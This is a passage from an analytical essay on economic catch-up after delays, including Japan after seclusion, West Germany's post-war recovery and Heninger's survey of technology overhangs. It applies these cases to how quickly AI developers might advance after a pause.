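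To catch up by adopting newer technology, a country needs workers who can operate it, firms that can organise production around it, and banks or markets that can finance it. Abramovitz called these abilities social capability, a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky, who had studied Japan. He argued that countries are rarely behind by accident, and that the weaknesses that held them back usually persist when they try to catch up. A country's potential for rapid growth is therefore greatest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

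Abramovitz tested the idea on output per hour in 16 countries between 1870 and 1979. He ranked them by starting productivity and by later growth, so a correlation of −1 would mean the further behind a country started, the faster it grew. The correlation was −0.59 between 1870 and 1913, +0.48 across the Second World War, and −0.92 between 1950 and 1979. The war had widened the followers' average gap behind the United States by 39 percent, but large gaps had existed for decades without such strong catch-up. Abramovitz thought catch-up was so strong after 1950 because the followers now also had better schooling, more experience with large firms, open markets and spare farm labour. Defeat had also weakened established interests in some of them.

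This history fits his argument, but all 16 countries were rich by 1979, so De Long's objection to Baumol's sample applies here too. Abramovitz acknowledged the bias. He also admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it. Without an independent measure, the explanation becomes circular, because one can always say that a country failed to catch up because it lacked the capability. Years of schooling are a rough substitute, and an observer who relied on them in 1960 would not have expected Botswana to catch up.

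### Why some countries never start

*Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) models growth in a country that gets technology from abroad but has to build up skills at home. Depending on its policies and starting position, the country either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology. That level does not depend on the frontier, so a growing backlog of unused foreign technology does not start growth. Gerschenkron, by contrast, expected that a large enough backlog would eventually overcome the obstacles.

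Acemoglu and colleagues are less pessimistic. In their 2026 model, as in Nelson and Phelps' equation, every country eventually grows as fast as the frontier, and absorptive capacity determines only how far behind the frontier it settles. If adoption becomes easier in proportion to the gap, halving a country's absorptive capacity halves its long-run income relative to the frontier. In the logistic equation, by contrast, adoption does not keep getting easier as the gap widens.

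Frontier technology can also be unsuited to poor countries. Breeders in rich countries develop seeds to resist local pests and diseases, and those seeds may do worse elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry, who estimate that such mismatches explain up to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

Leaders can even harm followers. In Abramovitz's example, factory-made British cotton ruined the Irish linen industry, and jobs in Britain and America drew away Ireland's young men. Estimates of Irish industrial output suggest that it still grew, but slowly. Even so, Ireland shows that closeness to the leader has drawbacks as well as benefits.

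### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Firms face the same problem. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Research therefore produces new knowledge and also keeps a firm's staff able to understand what other firms have found, so even a firm that only wants to copy needs to do some research.

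Some of a firm's knowledge is tacit: people learn it by doing the work and never write it down, such as the signs that a process is about to fail or which colleague can fix it. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could quickly acquire such knowledge by hiring specialists, paying consultants or taking over another company. Even newcomers who know their field well have to learn the firm's own needs and routines, and a study of new technical staff had found that this took considerable time. Samsung had the same difficulty with manufacturing skill, which it still had to learn after it had the machines.

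Even using a new kind of seed takes tacit knowledge. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, whose work Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, found that farmers were slow to adopt high-yielding varieties because they did not know how to use them. The farmers learned by trying the seeds themselves and from their neighbours.

Tacit knowledge limits how fast a follower can catch up. Suppose a leader took ten years to build up its know-how and then stopped, and that designs, papers and machines contain seven years' worth of it. A follower absorbs this part in one year. It learns the other three years' worth by practice, at the leader's original pace, so it catches up in four years, 2.5 times as fast as the leader. Even if it could absorb the first part overnight, it would still need three years, making it about 3.3 times as fast. In general, the follower can be at most 1/s times as fast as the leader,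 where s is the share of know-how it must learn by practice at the leader's pace. The limit is higher if the follower practises more efficiently than the leader did, for example because it knows which methods failed.

Cohen and Levinthal also described a danger they called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it. Its staff no longer recognise which developments matter, and rebuilding their expertise becomes more expensive with every advance they miss. AI developers that lost their researchers during a pause could face the same difficulty. However, the 1990 paper offers thin evidence for lockout, mainly a theoretical argument and the policy scholar Robert Reich's worry that Monsanto could not reverse its exit from one type of silicon manufacturing.

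Abramovitz thought that countries improve their schools and institutions as they gain experience with new technology, which then lets them adopt more of it. If he and Cohen and Levinthal are right, small early differences become large ones, because countries and firms that have begun to catch up get better at it while the others get worse. That would help explain why South Korea and Taiwan went from slow adopters to fast ones while many equally poor countries did not.

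### When copying is no longer enough

A latecomer that starts well must later change its methods. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) models this change as a decision about which managers to keep. Zilibotti restates the model more simply in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*.

Managers work for two periods, and their ability becomes known only after the first. Young managers have no savings and cannot borrow much, so they run small projects. Older managers can use past profits to run large projects, and large investments bring in foreign technology. An experienced manager is therefore useful for imitation even if he is not very able, but innovation depends on ability. An economy that keeps all its experienced managers invests and imitates more, while one that replaces the weak ones with newcomers runs smaller projects but innovates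 more.

Let a be the country's technology as a share of the frontier's. Its growth rate is

η/a + γ − 1

where η (eta) measures how much the country gains by imitating the frontier and γ (gamma) how well it builds on its own knowledge. The first term shrinks as the country approaches the frontier, because it has less to imitate relative to what it already has. The contribution of its own innovation, γ − 1, stays the same. Keeping every manager raises η, and replacing the weak ones raises γ.

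In the next table, each period is a year and the frontier grows at 2 percent. An economy that keeps all its managers has η = 0.01 and γ = 1, so all its growth comes from imitation. An economy that replaces weak managers has η = 0.005 and γ = 1.015.

| Share of frontier | Growth if all managers stay | Growth if weak managers go |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 33% | 3% | 3% |
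| 50% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 2% |

In the model, a country does better to keep its managers and imitate until it reaches a third of the frontier's level, and then to select managers and innovate. If it never switches, its growth slows to the frontier's 2 percent when it reaches half the frontier's level, and it stays at half. A country that would switch only after passing half is therefore trapped, because it never gets that far.

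The policies that helped a country at the start may later keep it from switching. Subsidies and barriers to entry raise the profits of established firms, so even weak managers can finance large projects and keep their positions. The 2002 paper adds that those who benefit can bribe politicians to preserve the policies. Gerschenkron's special institutions could therefore help a country start and later hold it back. But in the model, a poor country that switches too early gives up some of its fastest growth, so free competition is not the best policy everywhere.

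Zilibotti compared 47 emerging economies between 1965 and 2014. Growth slowed as countries approached the American level of output per worker, and it slowed more where starting a firm required more official procedures. In one of his estimates, as countries moved from 25 to 50 percent of the American level, annual growth fell by about 2.4 percentage points in those with high barriers to starting a firm and 1 point in those with low barriers. The fall was 2.7 points in countries with high corruption and 0.7 points in those with low corruption.

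These results fit the model but are weak evidence of cause and effect, and Zilibotti presents them all as correlations. The counts of procedures begin in 2004, after most of the growth he used them to explain, so countries may have simplified their rules after growing rich. When he used the number of procedures instead of dividing the countries into two groups, the effect was not quite statistically significant.

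### Is there a middle-income trap?

Some economists believe that countries are especially likely to stall at middle incomes. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011), in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, found that slowdowns in data starting in 1957 typically came at an income per head of around $17,000 in 2005 prices. They counted a slowdown when a country's income per head had grown by at least 3.5 percent a year for seven years and then grew at least 2 percentage points more slowly over the next seven. They left out countries with incomes below $10,000. In the version published in 2012, average growth in these slowdowns fell from 5.6 to 2.1 percent a year.

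The income at which this happens is less certain than it first seemed. With newer data, Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, found two clusters, one near $11,000 and one near $15,000. The journal version, *Growth slowdowns redux* (2014), says only that there may be two. The lower cluster partly reflects revised statistics. South Korea's main slowdown moved from 1997, when its income was about $17,800, to 1989, when it was about $10,600. Austria and Mexico joined the list because revisions raised their incomes just above the method's $10,000 minimum. The lower cluster may also be an artifact of that minimum, because the method cannot detect slowdowns just below it.

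Many of the countries on the list were also too rich to count as middle-income by the standards of their time. They averaged two-thirds of the leading country's income when they slowed down, and the estimated risk of a slowdown was highest at about three-quarters. The list includes Japan in the early 1970s and Britain in the late 1980s. Every catch-up model predicts slower growth that close to the leader. *Growth Slowdowns and the Middle-Income Trap* (Aiyar, Duval and colleagues, 2013) separates a trap from this normal slowing by counting only large, sudden and lasting departures from the path that conditional convergence predicts.

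Zilibotti places the range where countries risk stalling much lower, at 25 to 30 percent of frontier income. He finds a fixed dollar threshold hard to justify, because incomes rise throughout the world and countries once stagnated at far lower levels. He compares nine economies from the year each passed 15 percent of American income. South Korea and Taiwan kept converging quickly for 40 years or more, while Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand all slowed down. China had passed that level only in 2007.

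Pritchett and Summers offered an explanation that needs no threshold at all. A country's growth in any decade depends partly on things that do not last, such as a commodity boom. Countries with exceptional growth have usually had good luck as well as good policies, and most of them will be less lucky in the next decade. Suppose average growth is 2 percent and 30 percent of a country's lead over the average carries over from one decade to the next. A country that has just grown by 7 percent a year should then expect 3.5 percent. The drop of 3.5 points is almost the same as the average of 3.6 points that Eichengreen and colleagues found in 2013, although nothing in the example has gone wrong. (Their average is also high by construction, since they counted only drops of at least 2 points.)

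If growth simply reverts to the average, a slowdown should depend on how fast a country has been growing, whereas if there is a trap, it should depend on how rich the country has become. Eichengreen and colleagues found that faster earlier growth made a slowdown more likely, but the level of income remained significant. Slowdowns were also less likely in countries with more secondary and higher education and more high-technology exports, which fits the idea that countries near the frontier need to innovate. But their sample leaves out countries below $10,000, so we cannot tell from it whether poorer countries that grow fast slow down just as often.

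Reversion to the average probably explains more of the slowdowns than a trap does. It applies to countries at every income level, and it fits the short median length of fast-growth episodes. Patel and his co-authors also found that middle-income countries have recently grown faster than both rich and poor ones, which would be hard to explain if a trap stopped most of them. Still, some countries may have kept their old policies too long, as in Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti's model.

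### How a latecomer can pass the leader

In most of these models a borrower can at best catch up with the leader, but in practice leaders have been overtaken. According to figures Abramovitz used, Britain's output per hour was 14 percent above America's in 1870, equal in 1890 and 19 percent below in 1913.

In 1993 Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed a model in which the leader's own experience causes it to fall behind. Each country's industry becomes more productive with experience, and the leader's high productivity gives it high wages. Then a new technology appears that has more potential than the old one, but nobody has experience with it, and experience with the old technology does not carry over.

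Suppose workers in the leading country earn $8 an hour and make 10 units an hour with the old technology, so each unit costs 80 cents in wages. With the new technology they would at first make only 6 units an hour, at $1.33 each, so the leader's firms keep the old one. Workers in the follower country earn $4 an hour. They have no experience with the old technology and would make only 3 units an hour with it, also at $1.33 each, so they could not compete that way. With the new technology they make 6 units an hour at 67 cents each, undercutting the leader. As they gain experience, their productivity rises past 10 units an hour, and their country takes the lead.

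The leader's firms act sensibly in this example because experience spreads through the whole national industry. A firm that accepted early losses to learn the new technology would share the benefits with its competitors.

For this kind of leapfrogging to happen, the new technology must start out making between 5 and 10 units an hour. If it made more, the leader would adopt it at once and stay ahead, and if it made fewer, the follower could not undercut the leader. The range narrows as the difference in wages shrinks. Ordinary improvements build on existing experience, so they let the leader keep its position.

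The calculator industry went through such a break when electronic calculators replaced electromechanical ones. Cohen and Levinthal report that the change drove a number of firms out of the industry and radically changed the market. Skill in making precise gears and levers helped little in designing circuits. Hayakawa Electric, the Japanese firm later renamed Sharp, began selling a transistorised desk calculator in 1964, and Japanese companies led the world market by the early 1970s.

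The case does not show whether the established firms made the calculation in the model or failed to see how important electronics would become, which is how Cohen and Levinthal interpret such failures. Also, the newcomers were late only to calculators. Hayakawa already made radios and televisions, so they had the related knowledge that absorptive capacity requires.

America's overtaking of Britain seems to have had other causes. Abramovitz pointed out that the United States had the large markets and plentiful raw materials that the best new methods of the time needed. Britain may also have suffered from its early start, because its old equipment fitted together and had many owners, so replacing one part meant rebuilding others at someone else's expense. Abramovitz thought it was unsettled how much this had mattered. As followers close in, an old leader can also borrow from them in the fields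 where they have moved ahead.

### What speed to expect at each distance

When the gap is large, these mechanisms predict a very wide range of speeds. A country or firm with the right skills may reach a speed ratio of 4 or 5 for a time, while one without them may grow more slowly than the frontier. The size of the gap alone is therefore a poor guide to speed. Better guides are whether the latecomer has done related work before and how much of the know-how it can get from documents and machines. A latecomer's best decade is also a poor forecast of its next one, because some of that speed was probably luck.

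When the gap is small, speed ratios are low and vary less. In the example with the managers, a country at three-quarters of the frontier has a speed ratio of 1.1 if it has switched to innovation and about 0.7 if it has not. The policies of the country that has not switched would have given it a ratio of 5 at a tenth of the frontier.

A country at the frontier has nobody left to copy, so how fast it advances depends on innovation. A new leader can move the frontier faster than the old one did if it has found a technology with more room for improvement. American income per head has grown faster than Britain's did during the industrial revolution, but the two periods are roughly a century apart, and much of the difference may have causes other than the change of leader.

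## What happened where progress stopped and then resumed?

Unlike the latecomers described so far, which started late or advanced slowly, a developer after a pause is behind because it stopped. No historical case closely matches a worldwide AI pause, but several resemble it in part. Japan cut itself off from most of the world while Britain industrialised. West Germany and Japan lost much of their output at the end of the Second World War but kept most of their skilled workers. A few technologies stopped advancing for years while their inputs improved.

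### Japan after seclusion

The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled Japan from the 1600s, kept most foreigners out. For much of that time, anyone who imported a book in a language other than Dutch or Chinese risked execution. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to admit foreigners in 1854 and trade with the West in 1858. Ten years later, rebels overthrew the shogunate, and the new Meiji government made it official policy to absorb foreign knowledge.

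By then Britain had been developing steam engines, spinning machines and factories for about a century, so Japan had a huge backlog of technology to adopt. Yet its income per head grew by only 0.6 percent a year between 1870 and 1885 and by 1.4 percent between 1885 and 1900 (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein 2025, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*). Those rates are 0.3 and 0.7 times the frontier's usual 2 percent, though the ratios would be somewhat higher if measured against the frontier's slower growth at the time. Even so, according to recent estimates cited in the paper, Japan gained on Britain only from 1890.

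Japanese industry changed late but quickly. Between 1868 and 1883, manufactures made up about a quarter of the country's exports, with no upward trend. By 1896 their share had reached around 60 percent. Of the 37 economies that Juhász and colleagues compared, Japan had the largest shift towards manufactures between 1880 and 1910.

They attribute the delay to a shortage of books that Japanese people could read. They used library catalogues to count the technical books available in each of 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Translators had put just eight Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, and the language had no words for most of the machines. When a Japanese lord wanted to build a cotton mill, his adviser needed a year to have one English manual translated into Dutch, which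 the adviser could read. The mill opened eleven years after the lord hired the adviser.

The government set out to supply the missing words. Its Institute of Barbarian Books published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Translators built new words from familiar Chinese characters, so the telegraph became *denshin*, "electric message". The government employed 74 percent of the technical-book translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify between 1870 and 1885. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, more than in any other language except English and French.

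### Did the translations cause the growth?

To test their explanation, Juhász and colleagues estimated which industries had most to learn from Britain. They compared each industry's vocabulary, taken from 460 English technical manuals, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. Because the manuals were in English and the patents were British, the scores do not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate.

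If access to technical knowledge mattered, Japan's high-scoring industries should have grown faster, but only after the books appeared. Between 1875 and 1880, these industries grew more slowly than others. Between 1880 and 1910, an industry with a score one standard deviation higher increased its exports about 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. When growth is measured from 1875, the effect first becomes positive and statistically significant for the period ending in 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji Restoration. The slow early years lower the averages for the longer periods, so the change probably began several years before 1895.

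The timing makes free trade alone an unlikely explanation. It is harder to separate the effect of the books from that of the government's other policies. The share of boys in school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who could teach the tacit knowledge that books leave out. Better schooling should have helped every industry, but it may have helped most in those with the most new technology to learn.

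The comparison with other countries is also less clear-cut than it seems. Outside Japan, the link between score and export growth was 7.8 points stronger in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages than in countries that didn't. But in the countries that didn't, the link was negative, at −7.0 points, so the total effect for the four languages was less than one point, compared with 12 for Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan had more left to learn from British patents, which is plausible.

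The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but economic growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies for the delay and conclude that such books are necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient.

Japan's experience fits a pattern of slow restart, with catch-up a generation later. Lifting the restriction allowed Japan to use foreign technology, but the country still had to build the capacity to absorb it. Such a long delay is less likely after an AI pause of a few years, because developers would keep their shared technical language and much of their staff. Japan had also never been an industrial leader, so it had no earlier path of industrial growth to return to.

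### Jánossy's trend line

Economies damaged by the Second World War restarted much faster. In *The End of the Economic Miracle*, first published in German in 1966, the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that the post-war "miracles" were recoveries. He thought a country's long-run output depends on the size and skills of its workforce, which change slowly, while its short-run output also depends on having enough machines and workplaces for those people. A war can destroy machines much faster than skills, leaving workers who could produce far more than they do.

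Jánossy claimed that growth after a war stays fast until output reaches the level it would have had without the war, then falls back to the old rate. Suppose output would have grown by 2 percent a year in peacetime, but a war cuts it to half the level on that path, and it then grows by 8 percent a year. Output returns to the path after about 12 years, and growth drops to 2 percent. In the technology-gap models, growth instead slows gradually as the gap closes.

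West Germany is the standard example. In 1948 its output was only 64 percent of the 1938 level, while Britain's was 13 percent higher than before the war. Between 1950 and 1959 West German output grew by nearly 8 percent a year, faster than anywhere else in Europe. In *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) compare three explanations: ordinary catch-up with more productive countries, the destruction of old interest groups by war and occupation, and recovery from the collapse of 1944–46. They find that recovery explains far more of the difference between German and British growth than catch-up does. The interest-group explanation gets little support, because much of the pre-war system of regulation survived.

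Output in what became West Germany fell by about 60 percent between 1944 and 1946. Yet most factories survived, and industrial capacity in 1948 was 13 percent higher than in 1936. From mid-1944 Allied bombers had concentrated on power stations, fuel plants and railways, so coal and materials no longer reached the factories. Coal production in 1947 was only 52 percent of its 1938 level. Total factor productivity fell by about two-thirds between 1944 and 1946, then grew by 15 to 20 percent a year until 1950 as supplies recovered.

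These figures support Jánossy's claim that growth was a recovery but contradict his view that machines were scarce. If they had been, firms would have run the surviving ones at full capacity, but 44 percent of industrial machinery stood idle in late 1948. According to a Bocconi University summary of his work, the economic historian Tamás Vonyó has found that West Germany had more physical and human capital than ever before. He argues that low productivity held output down.

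Part of the problem was that workers and machines were in different places. Bombing had destroyed much of the housing in industrial cities, and millions of refugees had settled in rural areas. At the end of 1950, unemployment was 21.6 percent in rural Schleswig-Holstein and below 5 percent in industrial North Rhine-Westphalia. Housing workers near factories and restoring the coal supply can raise output quickly, since firms already know how to use what they have.

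### Did growth slow at the old trend line?

We can check Jánossy's prediction by extending each country's earlier trend in income per head and seeing what happened when the country returned to it. The table does this with Maddison's estimates, so its figures are approximate. It includes two trend lines for Japan because growth there was faster between the wars than before 1914.

| Country and earlier trend | Back on trend | Growth per year, 1950 until then | Growth per year, then until 1973 | 1973 income relative to trend |
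|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1870–1913 (1.6% a year) | 1960 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.3 times |
| Japan, 1870–1913 (1.5%) | 1954 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 3.4 times |
| Japan, 1913–1938 (2.3%) | 1960 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 2.1 times |

West Germany partly fits. Its growth halved around the time it regained the old line, but stayed above twice the old rate for another 13 years. Japan's growth did not slow at either line. Jánossy's book has a chapter called "The End of the Japanese Economic Miracle", yet Japanese income per head kept growing by about 8 percent a year until 1973.

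The date of recovery also depends heavily on the slope of the trend line. A secondary account on E-International Relations gives 1.9 percent a year as the productivity trend in Jánossy's model for West Germany. At that rate, the country would have regained the line near the end of the 1960s instead of in 1960. A defender of Jánossy could argue that better schooling had made Japan's line much steeper after the war. That may be true, but testing it requires a separate measure of skills, because the theory can never fail if we infer the line from the date growth slowed.

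Later studies support a weaker version of the claim. Dumke (1990), in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder*, compared reconstruction and the technology gap as explanations for growth in 16 rich countries between 1950 and 1980, and found that both contributed substantially. Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, followed countries over time instead of comparing only their averages. He found that reconstruction explained most of the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s in the core Western industrial nations, and that its completion ended the boom. In less industrialised members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fast growth from the late 1950s came largely from modernising the structure of the economy.

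This difference helps explain why output could keep growing past its pre-war path. A country that had been poor before the war could first recover and then adopt foreign technology it had never used. Japan's income per head in 1950 was only a fifth of America's, so regaining its pre-war path still left it far behind the frontier. West Germany started closer but also had room to catch up, because its output per hour had never reached 75 percent of Britain's before 1950.

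Output can also recover before productivity does. Vonyó (2014), in *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder*, found that West German industry grew between 1938 and 1955 entirely by using more labour and capital. Productivity rose quickly after 1948, but only enough to make up for the earlier fall. Catching up on the productivity growth missed since 1938 then helped keep industrial growth high until the end of the boom. For Hungary, *Socialist Industrialisation or Post-War Reconstruction?* describes growth between 1949 and 1967 as a gradual approach to the level that the workforce's skills allowed, which is close to Jánossy's theory.

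Of the historical cases, post-war recovery best supports the model in which developers return to the old curve. In 1950 West Germany's income per head was about 60 percent of its pre-1914 trend, or roughly 30 years behind at the old rate of growth. It recovered fully in ten years by growing at about four times the old rate, since it had to make up those 30 years as well as the ten that passed.

Much of West Germany's post-war recovery consisted of restoring earlier production, and its income per head did not pass the pre-war level until the 1950s. AI developers would not lose capabilities during a pause, so any progress after it would be new. The late 1950s are therefore a better guide. West German income per head still grew by nearly 6 percent a year between 1955 and 1960, although by then the country could also adopt technology from the United States, which had moved further ahead.

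### Heninger's search for overhangs

In a worldwide pause there would be nobody to borrow from, so Heninger looked for individual technologies that had stopped advancing while an important input kept improving. His survey for AI Impacts covered several hundred graphs from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, most of which track the best performance achieved over time.

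He looked for graphs that showed a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found one, he investigated the cause. He counted the case as an overhang only if both something outside the technology, such as a war or regulation, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the later growth. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised, whatever their graphs looked like. He summed up the result as "No."

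The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to military work. Engineers developed jet engines during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A driver set one new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record.

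The record then rose from 407 mph in August 1963 to 601 mph in November 1965, or about 85 mph a year, compared with about 14 mph a year between 1922 and 1939. The speed ratio was therefore around 6, and the restart was faster than in any of the national cases. However, the burst lasted only two years, did not quite reach the old trend line, and was followed by another pause. Heninger also noted that few people were trying to break the record. Even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and he thought someone might have used a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more.

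The graph for optical fibre looked most like an overhang. Fibre performance, measured as the amount of data a cable carries multiplied by the distance, stopped rising for a time and then grew rapidly back to its old trend. Most new generations of fibre systems needed one major change, but the fourth needed three changes that worked only together, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement. Progress in particle accelerators similarly slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up after a better design appeared. Heninger did not count these cases as overhangs because no outside restriction had held progress back.

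Alcohol was the best example of a ban that governments later reversed. During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, American manufacturing methods improved substantially, and foreign producers continued to make alcohol. If the potential savings had accumulated during the ban, alcohol should have been much cheaper once it was legal again. Heninger could not find comparable prices, so he used consumption, which was lower after Prohibition than before it. This is weak evidence that prices did not fall much, because price is only one influence on how much people drink, and the United States was in a deep depression in 1933.

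Heninger used nuclear power to show that people do not expect overhangs elsewhere. Reactors became cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made construction far more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could cut costs by a factor of ten, to 1960s levels. If they expected a return to the old trend, they would predict reactors a million times cheaper than today's. But the trend behind this figure covers only 1963 to 1966, and Heninger doubted that costs would have followed it for long. No one has tested the prediction, because the rules are still in force.

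### Why might overhangs be rare?

Heninger offered some explanations, which he described as more speculative than the survey. One is that bans seldom end completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. When bans do end, some restrictions often remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The following year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

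Heninger also cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that narrowly won or lost American state referendums. About 40 percent of the policies that passed were still in force a century later, which is a high share but also means that many such policies end. This explanation concerns how often a pause ends completely, and it gives no reason to expect a slow restart after one does.

The loss of money and talent does give such a reason. New technologies often make no profit, so they depend on investors who believe in their future, and even a temporary ban weakens that belief. Students will also have chosen other subjects, and experienced people will have changed careers. These losses should matter more in a long pause than in a short one, and less if developers can keep selling their existing models, because that income would help them pay their staff.

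Heninger's last explanation is that a pause may also slow progress in the technology's inputs. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so jet engines improved regardless of what happened to the cars. AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, so a pause could slow chip development, and the land speed record may overstate how much progress would accumulate during an AI pause.

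### Counterexamples and a missing comparison

A commenter at AI Impacts challenged the survey, arguing that most technologies do not build up an overhang because they are limited by research into the technology itself. If that research stops, there is nothing to catch up with. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would become cheaper during a pause. Optical fibre and particle accelerators fit the commenter's description of most technologies. The land speed record, the one case with a clear rebound, is closer to this view of AI, since its teams could eventually buy a much better engine that others had developed.

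Another reader proposed warships as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until 1936. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Navy's total tonnage rose from about 2 million to 11.3 million. Aircraft had improved greatly during the treaty years, so aircraft carriers were far more valuable by the time construction sped up.

Heninger examined this case after publishing the survey. The tonnage data seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the data mixed warships with supply ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. He also argued that a navy's size depends mainly on how much its country decides to spend. This objection seems right for total tonnage, because the United States would have built a huge fleet for a war with Japan even without the treaty. The improvement in aircraft is closer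 to an overhang, but the treaty did not stop navies from building carriers and learning to use them.

Others thought Heninger had defined overhangs too narrowly. One reader argued that nuclear power already has an overhang, because engineers have designed better reactors that almost nobody has built. If regulators relaxed the rules, the reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and then to speed up. Costs would still not return to the old trend, because materials set a minimum price. Japan's catch-up also began after a delay.

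The survey's main weakness is that it does not count the relevant failures. Heninger reports that many graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he does not say how many of those pauses had an outside cause or an input that kept improving. If only one of fifty such cases rebounded, an overhang would look very unlikely, but if there were only two cases, we could conclude almost nothing from the survey. A better study would start from a list of externally imposed halts and record what followed each one. Another reader suggested looking at technologies whose main input became cheap when a patent expired, which would add cases where the date the constraint would lift was known in advance.

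The survey is some evidence for the model in which progress resumes at its old rate, because a strong general tendency to rebound should have produced more than one example among several hundred graphs. It is much weaker evidence about technologies that depend on an input developers can buy. The only clear case of that kind rebounded at about six times its earlier pace, but for just two years.

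## What would AI developers have to catch up with after a pause?

Gerschenkron's latecomers borrowed technology that already worked in richer countries. An AI developer that resumed work after a pause could draw on whatever its rivals had learned in the meantime, on better or more plentiful chips, and on methods that researchers had proposed but nobody had yet used in a large training run. How much each would help depends on which developers pause and which kinds of work they stop.

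### Three kinds of pause

In the narrowest pause, one developer or country stops while the others carry on. Critics who warn of an overhang usually have in mind a worldwide pause in which every developer stops work on more capable systems but chip makers and researchers continue. A stricter worldwide pause would stop progress in chips and methods too.

A detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours a halt of possibly decades, falls between the two worldwide versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The coalition would also ban research that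 leads towards AI much smarter than humans. People could go on using existing models, and chip makers could continue production, but inspectors would track new chips and check how their owners used them. The stock of chips could therefore grow during the pause, while few new methods would be developed.

| What a developer finds when it resumes | One developer or country stopped | All stopped, but chips and ideas accumulated | Chips and research stopped too |
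|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' newer models | Yes | No | No |
| Better or more chips | Yes, if it can buy them | Yes, but probably fewer than without a pause | Hardly any |
| New methods | Yes, many proven at full scale | Yes, but proven only at small scale | Hardly any |
| A working example of the next system | Yes | No | No |
| Nearest historical case | Samsung in memory chips | Land speed record, 1939–1965 | None |

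The comparison with late industrialisation fails above all for the two worldwide pauses, because nobody would have built the next system. A Russian mill owner in the 1890s could find out what an English loom cost and how much cloth it made, and could hire someone who had run one. After a worldwide pause, developers could only extrapolate from past models to guess what a much larger training run would produce. If they guessed too high, there would be less to catch up with than everyone had expected.

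If only one developer pauses, the comparison errs in the other direction. Some AI companies publish their models for anyone to download, so a developer that had stopped for five years could be running a fairly recent model within days. Japan could not copy a cotton mill that quickly. But the developer might still not know how to train a better model, much as Samsung had a working design for a memory chip long before it matched the leaders.

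### How far behind do followers run?

The best evidence on how fast know-how reaches rivals comes from these downloadable models. The industry calls them open-weight because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined scores on many standard tests into a single index. For each day of the period, it then found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This comparison was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled datasets. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to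 six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November.

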